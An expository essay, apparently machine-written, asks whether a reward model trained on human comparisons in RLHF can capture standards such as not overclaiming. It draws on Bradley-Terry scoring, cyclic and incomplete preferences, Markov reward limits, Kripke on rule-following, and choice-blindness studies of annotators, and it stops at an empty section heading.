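# Can a reward learned from human feedback express standards that people invoke but do not consistently report?

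## Standards, reports and how a reward is learned from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People called annotators compare responses to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each response a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games, and chatbot developers later adopted it.

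Those developers mostly want more than a prediction of which answers people will choose. They want answers that meet standards such as being accurate and not overclaiming. Annotators appeal to the same standards when they criticise an answer, but follow them inconsistently when they choose between two. It is an open question whether a reward model trained on those choices can still express the standards. The question is difficult partly because "express" can mean several things.

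### An editor and two paragraphs

An editor tells every writer not to claim more than the evidence shows, and she changes "proves" to "suggests". But when someone asks her which of two paragraphs about a small drug trial is better, she often picks the one that claims more. That paragraph says that the drug lowers blood pressure, while the other says that it lowered blood pressure in these forty patients and that a larger trial might find otherwise.

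Her rule is a standard, meaning a measure of better and worse that people appeal to when they justify, criticise or correct a judgement and, most importantly, one by which a judgement can be mistaken. If a colleague points out that forty patients cannot support such an unqualified statement, the editor will probably admit that she picked wrongly rather than say that her taste has changed. People invoke a standard when they appeal to it as a reason, as the colleague does here. The training process records a report from the editor, in this case her click on the second paragraph.

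"Preference" is more ambiguous than either. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that it can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. The editor may be disposed to click on the confident paragraph and may enjoy it more, but would still judge the cautious one better if she had ten minutes to think. Her click does not show which of these produced it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) generalise the complaint, arguing that an ordering of options records what someone chose but not why. The same click could come from a dislike of hedging or from a failure to notice the overclaim.

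There is some evidence both that people fail to notice errors and that taste affects their choices. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers had language models answer in a more or less assertive tone, then compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with those that experts marked. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors and inconsistencies when the tone was assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports something closer to taste. In existing datasets of human choices, annotators chose hedged texts less often, and they chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones. They may be put off by "might" more than they are drawn to "certainly". But counting hedging words does not distinguish warranted hedges from needless ones, so the second finding shows a preference and does not by itself show that anyone broke a standard.

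Whether a report can be mistaken depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who supply evidence and those whose answers carry authority. The editor's click can mislead if it is evidence about whether a paragraph overclaims, but it is odd to call the click wrong if it has authority, as a vote does. The paper classes DeepMind's practice of asking annotators whether a response broke a particular rule, such as a rule against offering financial advice, under the evidence model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly interpret most annotation as data from which a machine can learn a standard.

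### From pairs of responses to a score

The first step is to collect comparisons. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same method to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each request. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

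The contractors had written instructions to weigh truthfulness and possible harm as well as what the user wanted. These criteria can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but for the final evaluation they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward in this project, which set the pattern for later ones, was therefore learned from reports that followed a different order of priorities from the one its designers cared about most.

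Much of the information in an annotator's judgment is lost when it is recorded as a comparison. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes annotators rating how much better one response is than another on a five- or eight-point scale, which training then reduces to a choice between the two. He adds that the chosen response need not be correct, only judged better than the alternatives shown. If both of the editor's paragraphs overclaim, one of them is still recorded as the preferred response.

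Reports also omit the reasons behind them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, observe that an annotator may weigh correctness against politeness, safety and clarity, while the model receives a single signal with no breakdown. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a report without reaching the reward model, such as whether the editor had accuracy or readability in mind when she clicked.

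Next comes the scoring network. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, which the network computes once it has read the request and the whole response. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(a) is the score of response a, the chance that an annotator chooses a over b is

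P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches certainty as the lead of a over b grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his book that only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore show which of two responses is ahead and by how much, but the formula sets no score at which a response begins to satisfy a standard.

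Solving the formula for the difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

r(a) − r(b) = log( P / (1 − P) )

If annotators choose one response over another 70% of the time, its odds of being chosen are 0.7 to 0.3, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 0.85. So its score should be about 0.85 higher than the other's. At 90% the difference would be about 2.2, and at 50% it would be zero.

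Training finds such scores by reducing a loss. For each pair, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. A model that scores everything equally pays about 0.69 on every pair. Suppose now that the editor, over a hundred such occasions, picks the confident paragraph 70 times. Write d for the lead of the confident paragraph and P for the chance that the formula assigns to it. The average loss is

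−0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P)

and its slope with respect to d works out as P − 0.7. The slope is zero where P equals 0.7, at a lead of 0.85, and there the loss has fallen to about 0.61. Any other lead does worse, including every lead for the cautious paragraph. The editor's rule about evidence does not enter the calculation.

A real network uses the same weights for tens of thousands of requests, so it cannot fit each pair separately. The lead in one pair depends on what the network has learned from similar pairs. This lets a reward model score responses that nobody has compared, but it also means that a pattern in one part of the data can affect scores in other parts.

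In the last step, the reward model takes the annotators' place. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point:

r(response) − β log( new probability / original probability )

β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the drift. If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, it would multiply the odds of one response against another by exp(lead/β). Suppose the model was at first equally likely to write either of two paragraphs, and the confident one has a lead of 0.85. With β at 1, the model ends up writing the confident paragraph 70% of the time, the same rate at which the editor chose it. With β at 0.1, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1. Actual training stops short of the optimum,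 but the arithmetic shows how a moderate preference in the reports can become an almost fixed habit in the model.

### What it would be for a reward to "express" a standard

"Express" can mean that some score function matches the standard, and in that sense a reward can represent it. Such a function is easy to find for the editor's two paragraphs, since one that subtracts a point for every claim stronger than the trial supports will rank the cautious paragraph first. Whether one exists for every text, and for standards that conflict, depends on the functions and the standards, not on how annotators behave.

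A stricter sense requires the reports to identify the standard, which means singling out the function that matches it from all the others. Suppose that in every pair the editor has judged, the paragraph with the better-supported claims was also the shorter one, and she chose it each time. A function that favors shorter paragraphs would then fit her choices just as well as one that checks claims against evidence. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two functions, but her choice in a single pair where the longer paragraph was better supported might.

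Finally, a trained reward model carries the standard if it actually scores by it. One can test this directly by changing "lowered" to "lowers" in a paragraph about the trial, leaving the description of the evidence alone, and seeing whether the score falls. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test, in which researchers attached different confidence scores to identical responses. The reward models favoured the version with the higher confidence, whether or not people had originally chosen the response. An attached confidence score is cruder than a claim that goes beyond its evidence, so the result does not settle the editor's case, but it does show that the question can be tested. Hardly anyone outside the companies can run such tests on commercial systems. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the link from annotation data to model behaviour largely unaudited, because companies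 keep the process closed.

The senses are only partly connected. A reward model cannot learn a standard that no score function represents, but it could learn one that the reports fail to identify. The reward model starts as a language model, and its original training text includes many objections to overclaiming. When two score functions fit the reports equally well, that earlier training might lead the model towards the editor's standard or towards something else. Even if the reports identify a single function, training may never find it.

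### The argument for a negative answer

The case against the reward model is short.

1. Training fits the reward to reports.
2. Reports depart from the standard systematically.
3. Nothing in the fitting corrects a systematic departure.
4. So the reward expresses the reports and not the standard.

It matters that the errors are systematic, because the method has allowed for random error from the start. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which makes the predicted chance of a choice 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability, plus 0.05. A response that people choose 70% of the time then needs a score lead of about 0.96, rather than the 0.85 given by the plain formula. The correction widens the lead without changing which response is ahead. This is sensible if an editor picked the cautious paragraph 70% of the time and otherwise slipped at random, but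 for the editor who picks the confident one 70% of the time, it pushes the score further in the wrong direction.

Premise 1 reads like a description of the procedure, but it is open to challenge because developers can collect more than choices. They can use annotators' comments to infer criteria that nobody stated, or write the standards out and score responses against them. Whether a reward has to rest on reports alone depends on how well these methods work.

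Premise 2 is about people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind RLHF: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. Learning a standard also requires the preference to match the standard, and a preference can be mistaken. Testing the premise therefore means asking whether the reasons people invoke are the standards they judge by, how consistently they judge model responses, and which standards never appear in their reports.

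Premise 3 is mostly a mathematical claim. It depends on how reward fitting handles inconsistent reports, and on whether we can tell a standard from a bias using only people's choices.

The argument's final step needs a separate test, because a network might learn a standard even if nothing in the reports it was trained on favored it. Only examining what trained reward models have learned can show whether this happens. The argument also leaves open the prior question of whether a single score can represent a standard. If no single score could match a standard, a learned reward could not express it even if people's reports were perfectly faithful.

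## Whether a single score can represent a standard at all

A score can represent nearly any standard that ranks single answers. Suppose the editor's standard puts the cautious paragraph about the drug trial first, a paragraph with "suggests" second and one with "proves" last. Score each paragraph by counting how many of the others it beats or equals. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, which gives the right order. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, uses this count to turn annotators' comparisons into ratings. The count works for any finite set of responses if the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that, of any two responses, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitive means that if a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

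The count works because, if response a is better than response b, transitivity implies that a beats or equals every other response that b beats or equals. Since a also beats b, its count is higher. Equally good responses get equal counts. Completeness and transitivity are also necessary, because the ordering of numbers has both properties and so cannot reproduce a ranking that lacks either.

Responses have a maximum length, so each prompt has a finite number of possible responses, and a single score can represent any ranking of them. Because a reward model receives the prompt along with the response, it can apply different criteria to a question about blood pressure than to a request for a limerick. A single score can also represent conflicting standards if some rule settles the conflicts. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness in their final evaluation.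 If each has a whole-number rating from 0 to 10, then 11 times truthfulness plus helpfulness gives that order, because one point of truthfulness changes the score by 11 and helpfulness can change it by at most 10.

All this shows only that a function exists, and computing it may be infeasible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of rating road networks by whether some route below a certain length visits every city, which is a very hard problem. They also object that a score loses what evaluative words mean. Words like "honest" and "novel" describe a thing as well as evaluate it, while "better" describes almost nothing. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with existing work in the field, and a score of 7.2 doesn't record that comparison.

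That is true of the number, but the network could make the comparison while computing it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. The loss matters if someone wants an explanation, since a score of 7.2 doesn't tell a writer why "proves" should be "suggests". But the score can still match the judgments that follow from the standard. Standards that violate one of the two conditions, or that depend on more than the prompt and the response, are harder to represent with a score.

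### When neither answer is better

Sometimes a standard does not rank two good answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may find neither better without thinking they are equally good. The editor could face a similar choice between a paragraph that any patient can follow and one that gives a clinician the exact figures.

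Giving the two paragraphs the same score can misrepresent the editor's judgment that neither is better. Suppose a writer fixes a typo in the clear paragraph. The corrected version is better than the original, so it needs a higher score, which also puts it above the precise paragraph. If the editor still thinks neither the corrected paragraph nor the precise one is better, the scores are wrong. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it distinguishes incomparable answers from tied ones.

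A single score can preserve every verdict the standard gives, because any incomplete ranking of finitely many responses can be extended to a complete one. But the score also adds verdicts that the standard does not give, sometimes by large margins. Suppose a very clear paragraph scores 2 points higher than a moderately clear one, and the standard does not rank the precise paragraph against either. Whatever the precise paragraph scores, it will be at least 1 point away from one of them. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, fully optimised training would turn a 1-point difference into odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the model would almost always write the higher-scoring of two paragraphs that the standard does not rank against each other.

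Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that scalar utilities are at best approximations. They list several alternatives, including scores with several components. If the clear paragraph scores 8 for clarity and 3 for precision, and the precise one scores 3 and 8, neither ranks above the other because each is worse on one component. Raising the clear paragraph's clarity score to 8.1 makes it better than it was, but still doesn't rank it above the precise one. Another option is to give each response a range of scores and rank two responses only when their ranges do not overlap.

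Both methods represent the gap, but the language model still has to write something. If developers weight the components and add them up, they are back to a single score, which ranks options even where the standard does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options on each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. A chatbot built this way could show the user both paragraphs when the second stage gives no answer.

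### Choices that go in a circle

A single score also cannot represent preferences that form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Majorities easily produce cycles even when each annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank three responses abc, bca and cab, two prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Liu and colleagues also show that if at least three annotators draw their rankings from a certain random model, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But these cycles come from pooling people, and what a majority prefers need not be a standard.

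Cycles in one person's choices often have a similar explanation. Amidei describes an annotator who judges two pairs of sentences by their grammar and the third by its fluency. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built test data the same way. They used a dataset that rates each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and looked for sets of responses that formed a cycle when the criterion changed from pair to pair. Bradley-Terry reward models correctly predicted between 50% and 63% of the choices. They could hardly have done much better, since any single score gets at least one pair wrong in a cycle of three. Yet honesty alone produced no cycles in these data, because each response had a single honesty rating.

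Language models, which often replace annotators, are inconsistent in ways that simple noise does not explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, the inconsistencies were too structured to come from one ordering plus independent noise, and a mixture of several coherent orderings often predicted the choices better. Two of the tasks compared city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The correct ranking of such quantities cannot contain a cycle, so any cycle in those comparisons must come from the model's errors.

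How often cycles occur depends on the judge. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of comparisons between long answers, also tests language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. After preferring a to b and b to c, GPT-4o preferred c to a in 4.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random.

A rule that someone might sincerely invoke can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an editor prefers the better-supported of two paragraphs if their ratings for support differ by at least 2 points, and otherwise prefers the clearer one. Paragraph a has 5 for support and 1 for clarity, b has 4 and 2, and c has 3 and 3. Her rule puts b above a, c above b, and a above c. No single score can represent these preferences, though she would probably revise the rule if someone pointed out the cycle.

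A model that predicts choices without scoring each response separately can match it. The simplest kind reads both responses together and estimates which one people will choose. This takes many more calculations, since a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and the estimate can depend on which response comes first. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers. With two numbers, x and y, the lead of a over b is

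x(a) · y(b) − y(a) · x(b)

If y is 1 for every response, this reduces to x(a) − x(b), the ordinary difference between two scores. But if three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each leads the next by about 0.87, which the logistic curve converts to a 70% chance of being chosen over it. Longer lists of numbers can match any pattern of leads among a finite set of responses. In the editor's example, the clear and precise paragraphs can have even odds against each other both before and after the typo is fixed, while the corrected version still leads the original. Zhang and colleagues' model predicted all the choices in their cyclic data, although the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

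*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a drawback of this flexibility. If each response is represented by only two numbers, no response can beat every member of a cycle. Using more numbers does not remove the problem, because for any fixed number of them, some cycle is complicated enough to cause it. The paper therefore adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a test in which models must typically pick the good answer out of four, the combination scored 70.95% with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, against 70.10% for a plain score. This task does not require cyclic preferences, so the small gain is weak evidence that cycles matter, but it suggests that a single score loses little on ordinary judgements of quality.

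Pairwise models also don't settle what to write when every answer loses to another. Liu and colleagues discuss training two language models against each other until neither can gain by changing its answers. If no response wins a majority against all the others, the trained model chooses at random among several. This can preserve a diversity of opinion, but a random choice is unlikely to satisfy an editor who wants her rule followed.

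### How an answer was reached

A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has to give identical texts the same score. But some standards depend on how a text was produced. An editor might require her writers to read the trial report, not just the press release. Two writers could then hand in identical paragraphs even though only one had followed the rule.

The remedy is to expand the reward model's input. It can include a log of the chatbot's searches and the documents it opened, along with its answer, and the counting argument then applies to prompt, log and answer together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a reward cannot express the value of keeping a promise unless its input contains the relevant history. For example, if a chatbot agrees in its first message to mark every estimate as an estimate, a reward model that receives only the tenth message cannot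 detect whether the chatbot kept that promise.

### Treating like cases alike

Some standards apply to several answers at once. Suppose two writers submit paragraphs about two trials that are alike in every relevant respect. The editor could reasonably accept both (verdict A) or send both back (verdict B), but it would be unfair to accept one and return the other. If a chatbot takes over the editor's job, it handles the two submissions in separate conversations, and a reward model scores each verdict separately. Training raises the average score over all conversations, so only the sum of the two scores matters for these cases.

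Let r1 be the score of the verdict in the first case and r2 the score in the second. The standard requires accepting both to beat accepting only the first:

r1(A) + r2(A) > r1(A) + r2(B), so r2(A) > r2(B)

It also requires returning both to beat returning only the first:

r1(B) + r2(B) > r1(B) + r2(A), so r2(B) > r2(A)

These requirements contradict each other, so no pair of score functions can satisfy them. Any other way of combining the scores also fails if raising one score never lowers the total, because each requirement still forces the same inequality. The second verdict's score would have to depend on the first verdict.

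A score for the pair avoids this difficulty, because it can be 1 for (A, A) and (B, B) and 0 for (A, B) and (B, A). The chatbot can learn from this score without seeing both cases together. If it accepts each paragraph independently with probability p, its expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when it accepts half the time, 0.82 when it accepts 90% of the time, and 1 when it always gives the same verdict.

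Separate scores fail when consistency matters and either verdict would be acceptable. When one verdict is right, the chatbot can treat like cases alike by getting each one right. For example, if both paragraphs deserve to be accepted, scoring A (accept) above B in each case makes (A, A) the best outcome.

### Rewards that score one step at a time

Reinforcement learning researchers have proved similar results for Markov rewards, which score each step from the current state and action alone. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether such a reward can make a chosen set of policies, and only those, optimal. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. One example reverses the editor's problem: there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable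 policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. A Markov reward also cannot express the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the policies in them became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient method that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists.

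Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider whether a single reward can rank every policy correctly when a task has several goals, each with its own reward. They prove that this is possible only if the task amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of those rewards. Judging a policy by its worst result, as some ideas of fairness require, usually can't be reduced to such a sum. Suppose one chatbot scores 6 for accuracy in each of two languages, a second scores 10 and 2, and a third scores 2 and 10. The first chatbot is best when judged by its worst result. But a weighted sum ranks it above the second only if the second language has the larger weight, and above the third only if the first language does, so no weighted sum ranks it above both.

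A single score also fails to represent strict priorities between policies, even though 11 times truthfulness plus helpfulness worked for single answers. Policies have average ratings, which can differ by less than a whole point. If one policy averages 8.00 for truthfulness and 9 for helpfulness, and another averages 8.01 and 2, strict priority for truthfulness ranks the second higher, but the formula scores it about 90 and the first 97. With a heavier weight on truthfulness, the formula still fails when the difference in truthfulness is small enough. Few people would want the second policy, so the limitation may matter little in this case.

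A third kind of task concerns what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", and a practical version would be an instruction to keep every edit to a document reversible. If the environment is known, a designer could list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. No single reward does this across all environments, because the list depends on how each environment works.

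These results hardly apply to a single chatbot answer. While a language model writes, its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so the final state contains the whole answer and a Markov reward given at that point can be any function of it. Skalse and Abate also concede that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. They ask for more because training rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. For the editor, scores that are higher for A in both cases make (A, A) the best outcome, but they also put (A, B) above (B, B), even if she would rather be consistently strict than unfair.

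In principle, a wider input solves the like-cases problem, much as a log helps with standards about method. But Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on whole histories are hard to learn, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a utility function over histories is so flexible that a shopper's purchase of ten apples and two oranges could reflect a liking for apples or a liking for exactly that sequence of purchases. Choices may not reveal which explanation is right. For like cases, the missing information is whether two different writers got the same treatment. Annotators who compare two responses to the same prompt never report this, and a thousand submissions form 499,500 pairs.

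## Whether the reasons people invoke are the standards they judge by

A score can match the editor's standard only if she has one. A sceptic could say that her recorded clicks are her real judgement and that her recorded remarks about overclaiming merely accompany it. On that view, a reward model that scores confident paragraphs higher represents her judgement accurately.

### Seeming right and being right

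The philosophical version of this doubt comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and its best-known form from Saul Kripke's 1982 book about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's example. A woman who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past sums fit both functions, so they cannot show that 125 accords with what she meant. More sums would not help, because any finite list also fits some function that differs from addition beyond that list. A general rule in her head would not help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too.

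The editor's corrections raise the same problem. Suppose every trial she has dealt with had fewer than a thousand patients. Her corrections fit the rule "never claim more than the evidence shows", but they fit equally well a rule that forbids overclaiming for trials of under a thousand patients and requires the bolder wording for larger ones. Nobody would seriously think she follows the second rule, but it is hard to say which fact about her excludes it.

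One objection to the view that a person means addition by "+" if she is disposed to give the sum is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who regularly forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that 28 is wrong, but if her dispositions fix what she means by "+", she means some odd function for which 28 is correct, and no systematic habit of hers could be an error. Kripke adds that meaning addition has consequences for what she should answer, whereas a disposition concerns only what she will answer. Wittgenstein had similarly insisted that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it.

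A reward model fit to clicks is in effect a dispositional account of the annotator's standard, meaning it defines the standard by what she tends to choose. If the editor picks the confident paragraph 70% of the time, the account cannot classify those picks as errors. Calling them errors requires evidence about her standard other than the clicks.

The editor could also be wrong in more than one way. Her pick can break her own rule, and her rule can be a bad one for summaries of drug trials. *Going on as one ought*, a paper on Kripke, draws a similar distinction between two senses in which he takes 125 to be the correct answer to "68 plus 57". It is the sum of the two numbers, and it is also the value, for those numbers, of the function the speaker meant by "plus".

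Philosophers have not agreed on an answer to Kripke's sceptic. On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke offers a solution that replaces the search for a fact inside the person with the question of when a community would say that she means addition. The community would say so if her answers agree with everyone else's often enough and her wrong answers look like slips in a shared procedure, as 28 does and 5 does not. Critics object that applying this test is itself a case of following a rule, so the solution presupposes what it was meant to explain. This is a serious problem for a theory of what meaning is, but it matters less if the aim is only to find out whether an editor holds a standard.

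### Signs that someone holds a standard

In ordinary life, much of the evidence that people judge by the standards they invoke comes from what they do after the judgement. The woman who forgot to carry will change 28 to 38 when someone points out the missing ten, but she would have no reason to if she had meant the odd function all along. Similarly, the editor is ready to withdraw her pick over the forty patients, whose number would be irrelevant if she simply liked confident prose. She also accepts the criticism when the sentence is her own, and she expects other writers to follow the rule whether or not they share her taste. People do not usually treat a mere preference, such as a fondness for short paragraphs, this way.

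Each of these signs can mislead. A new annotator might withdraw a judgement just to please a supervisor, so withdrawal is stronger evidence if she gives way when a colleague points out a real overclaim but holds firm when the alleged overclaim isn't there. The signs are also finite behaviour, so Kripke's sceptic could invent a deviant standard to fit them. But they do help to distinguish between the explanations that people take seriously, such as a slip, a taste, or a rule that someone recites without holding it. An ordinary comparison contains none of this evidence, because the annotator clicks once and nobody challenges her.

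### Reasons that come after the choice

Substantial evidence in psychology suggests that people often make up their reasons afterwards. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

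Another of their experiments is closer to the annotator's situation. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in the cold group said that these features had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features seem irritating. An annotator could make the same mistake if she likes an answer for its confident tone, therefore thinks it accurate, and then cites its accuracy as her reason for liking it.

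Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, often using theories from their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. As evidence, they note that people who had only read about the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this account, a stated reason can be correct if the plausible cause is the actual one, but the speaker can't know this any better than an observer can.

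The studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study concerns the causes of a decision, and that people might still be able to introspect the deciding itself. The most important limit for standards is that the stockings were identical. No pair was better than another, so a shopper who gave the weave of her pair as her reason was wrong to imply that it was better, whatever had caused her choice. The study does not show whether shoppers judge by the weave when the weaves differ.

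Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, makes a similar argument about moral judgement. His main example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then emotional damage, and many still insist it was wrong after finding that the story rules out both. Haidt compares them to lawyers building a case. He also cites a study in which American and Brazilian participants judged offensive but harmless acts. How much an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it did harm.

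If harm were the standard behind these verdicts about incest, people should reconsider on learning that there was none. Many do not, which is good evidence that people can sincerely give a reason they don't judge by. But incest is an unusually emotional subject, unlike an overclaim about blood pressure. Haidt presents his wider theory as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. He says it describes how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to, and notes that following intuition can have disastrous results in public policy. His definition of a moral judgement refers to virtues that a culture expects everyone, or everyone in some group, to pursue. This is close to the sign that the editor expects other writers to follow her rule.

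### Secretly swapped choices

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more direct way to separate choices from explanations. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of fifteen trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had chosen. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that explanations after a swap did not differ significantly from ordinary ones on measures such as certainty and specificity. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

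The swap can also affect what people like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such experiments come to prefer the swapped-in option more within seconds.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the annotation of chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single response, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. The page did not label the response A or B, and it did not show the other response.

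Participants detected only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Wu had language models sort each justification by the response it described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification described | Number of 200 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
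| The response originally rejected | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

A fifth of the justifications defended the rejected response by citing its content. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by the devil's association with Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But more than a third of the justifications still matched the response originally chosen, even though the screen showed the other one. These participants apparently remembered something of what they had liked about their first choice.

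The experiment shows that a justification written after a click can be a poor record of what led to it, which is a warning for anyone who plans to learn standards from annotators' comments. But it is easy to read too much into the 91%. Each swap came after the click, so the experiment did not make any of the recorded choices wrong. (Wu studied wrong labels separately, by flipping them before training reward models.) The choices were also difficult, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Professional annotators can often see both responses throughout, which should make a swap easier to spot.

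People may also notice more than they mention. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils as they chose between photographs or faces. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people had detected the change and kept quiet. Some of the comparisons rest on few people; in the first experiment, only 11 provided data on unreported swaps. Johansson, however, told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the 2005 study had confirmed that the effect was real and that participants were not just afraid to speak up. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described the manipulation afterwards but had never objected during the task.

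Wu argues that the difference does not matter for training, since a platform cannot record an objection that nobody makes. But it does matter for whether people have standards. If someone knows that the answer is not hers and defends it because she was asked to, she is acting as an advocate. Her justification shows what she thinks could be said for the answer, and is not evidence that she has lost track of her own judgement.

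### Language models under the same test

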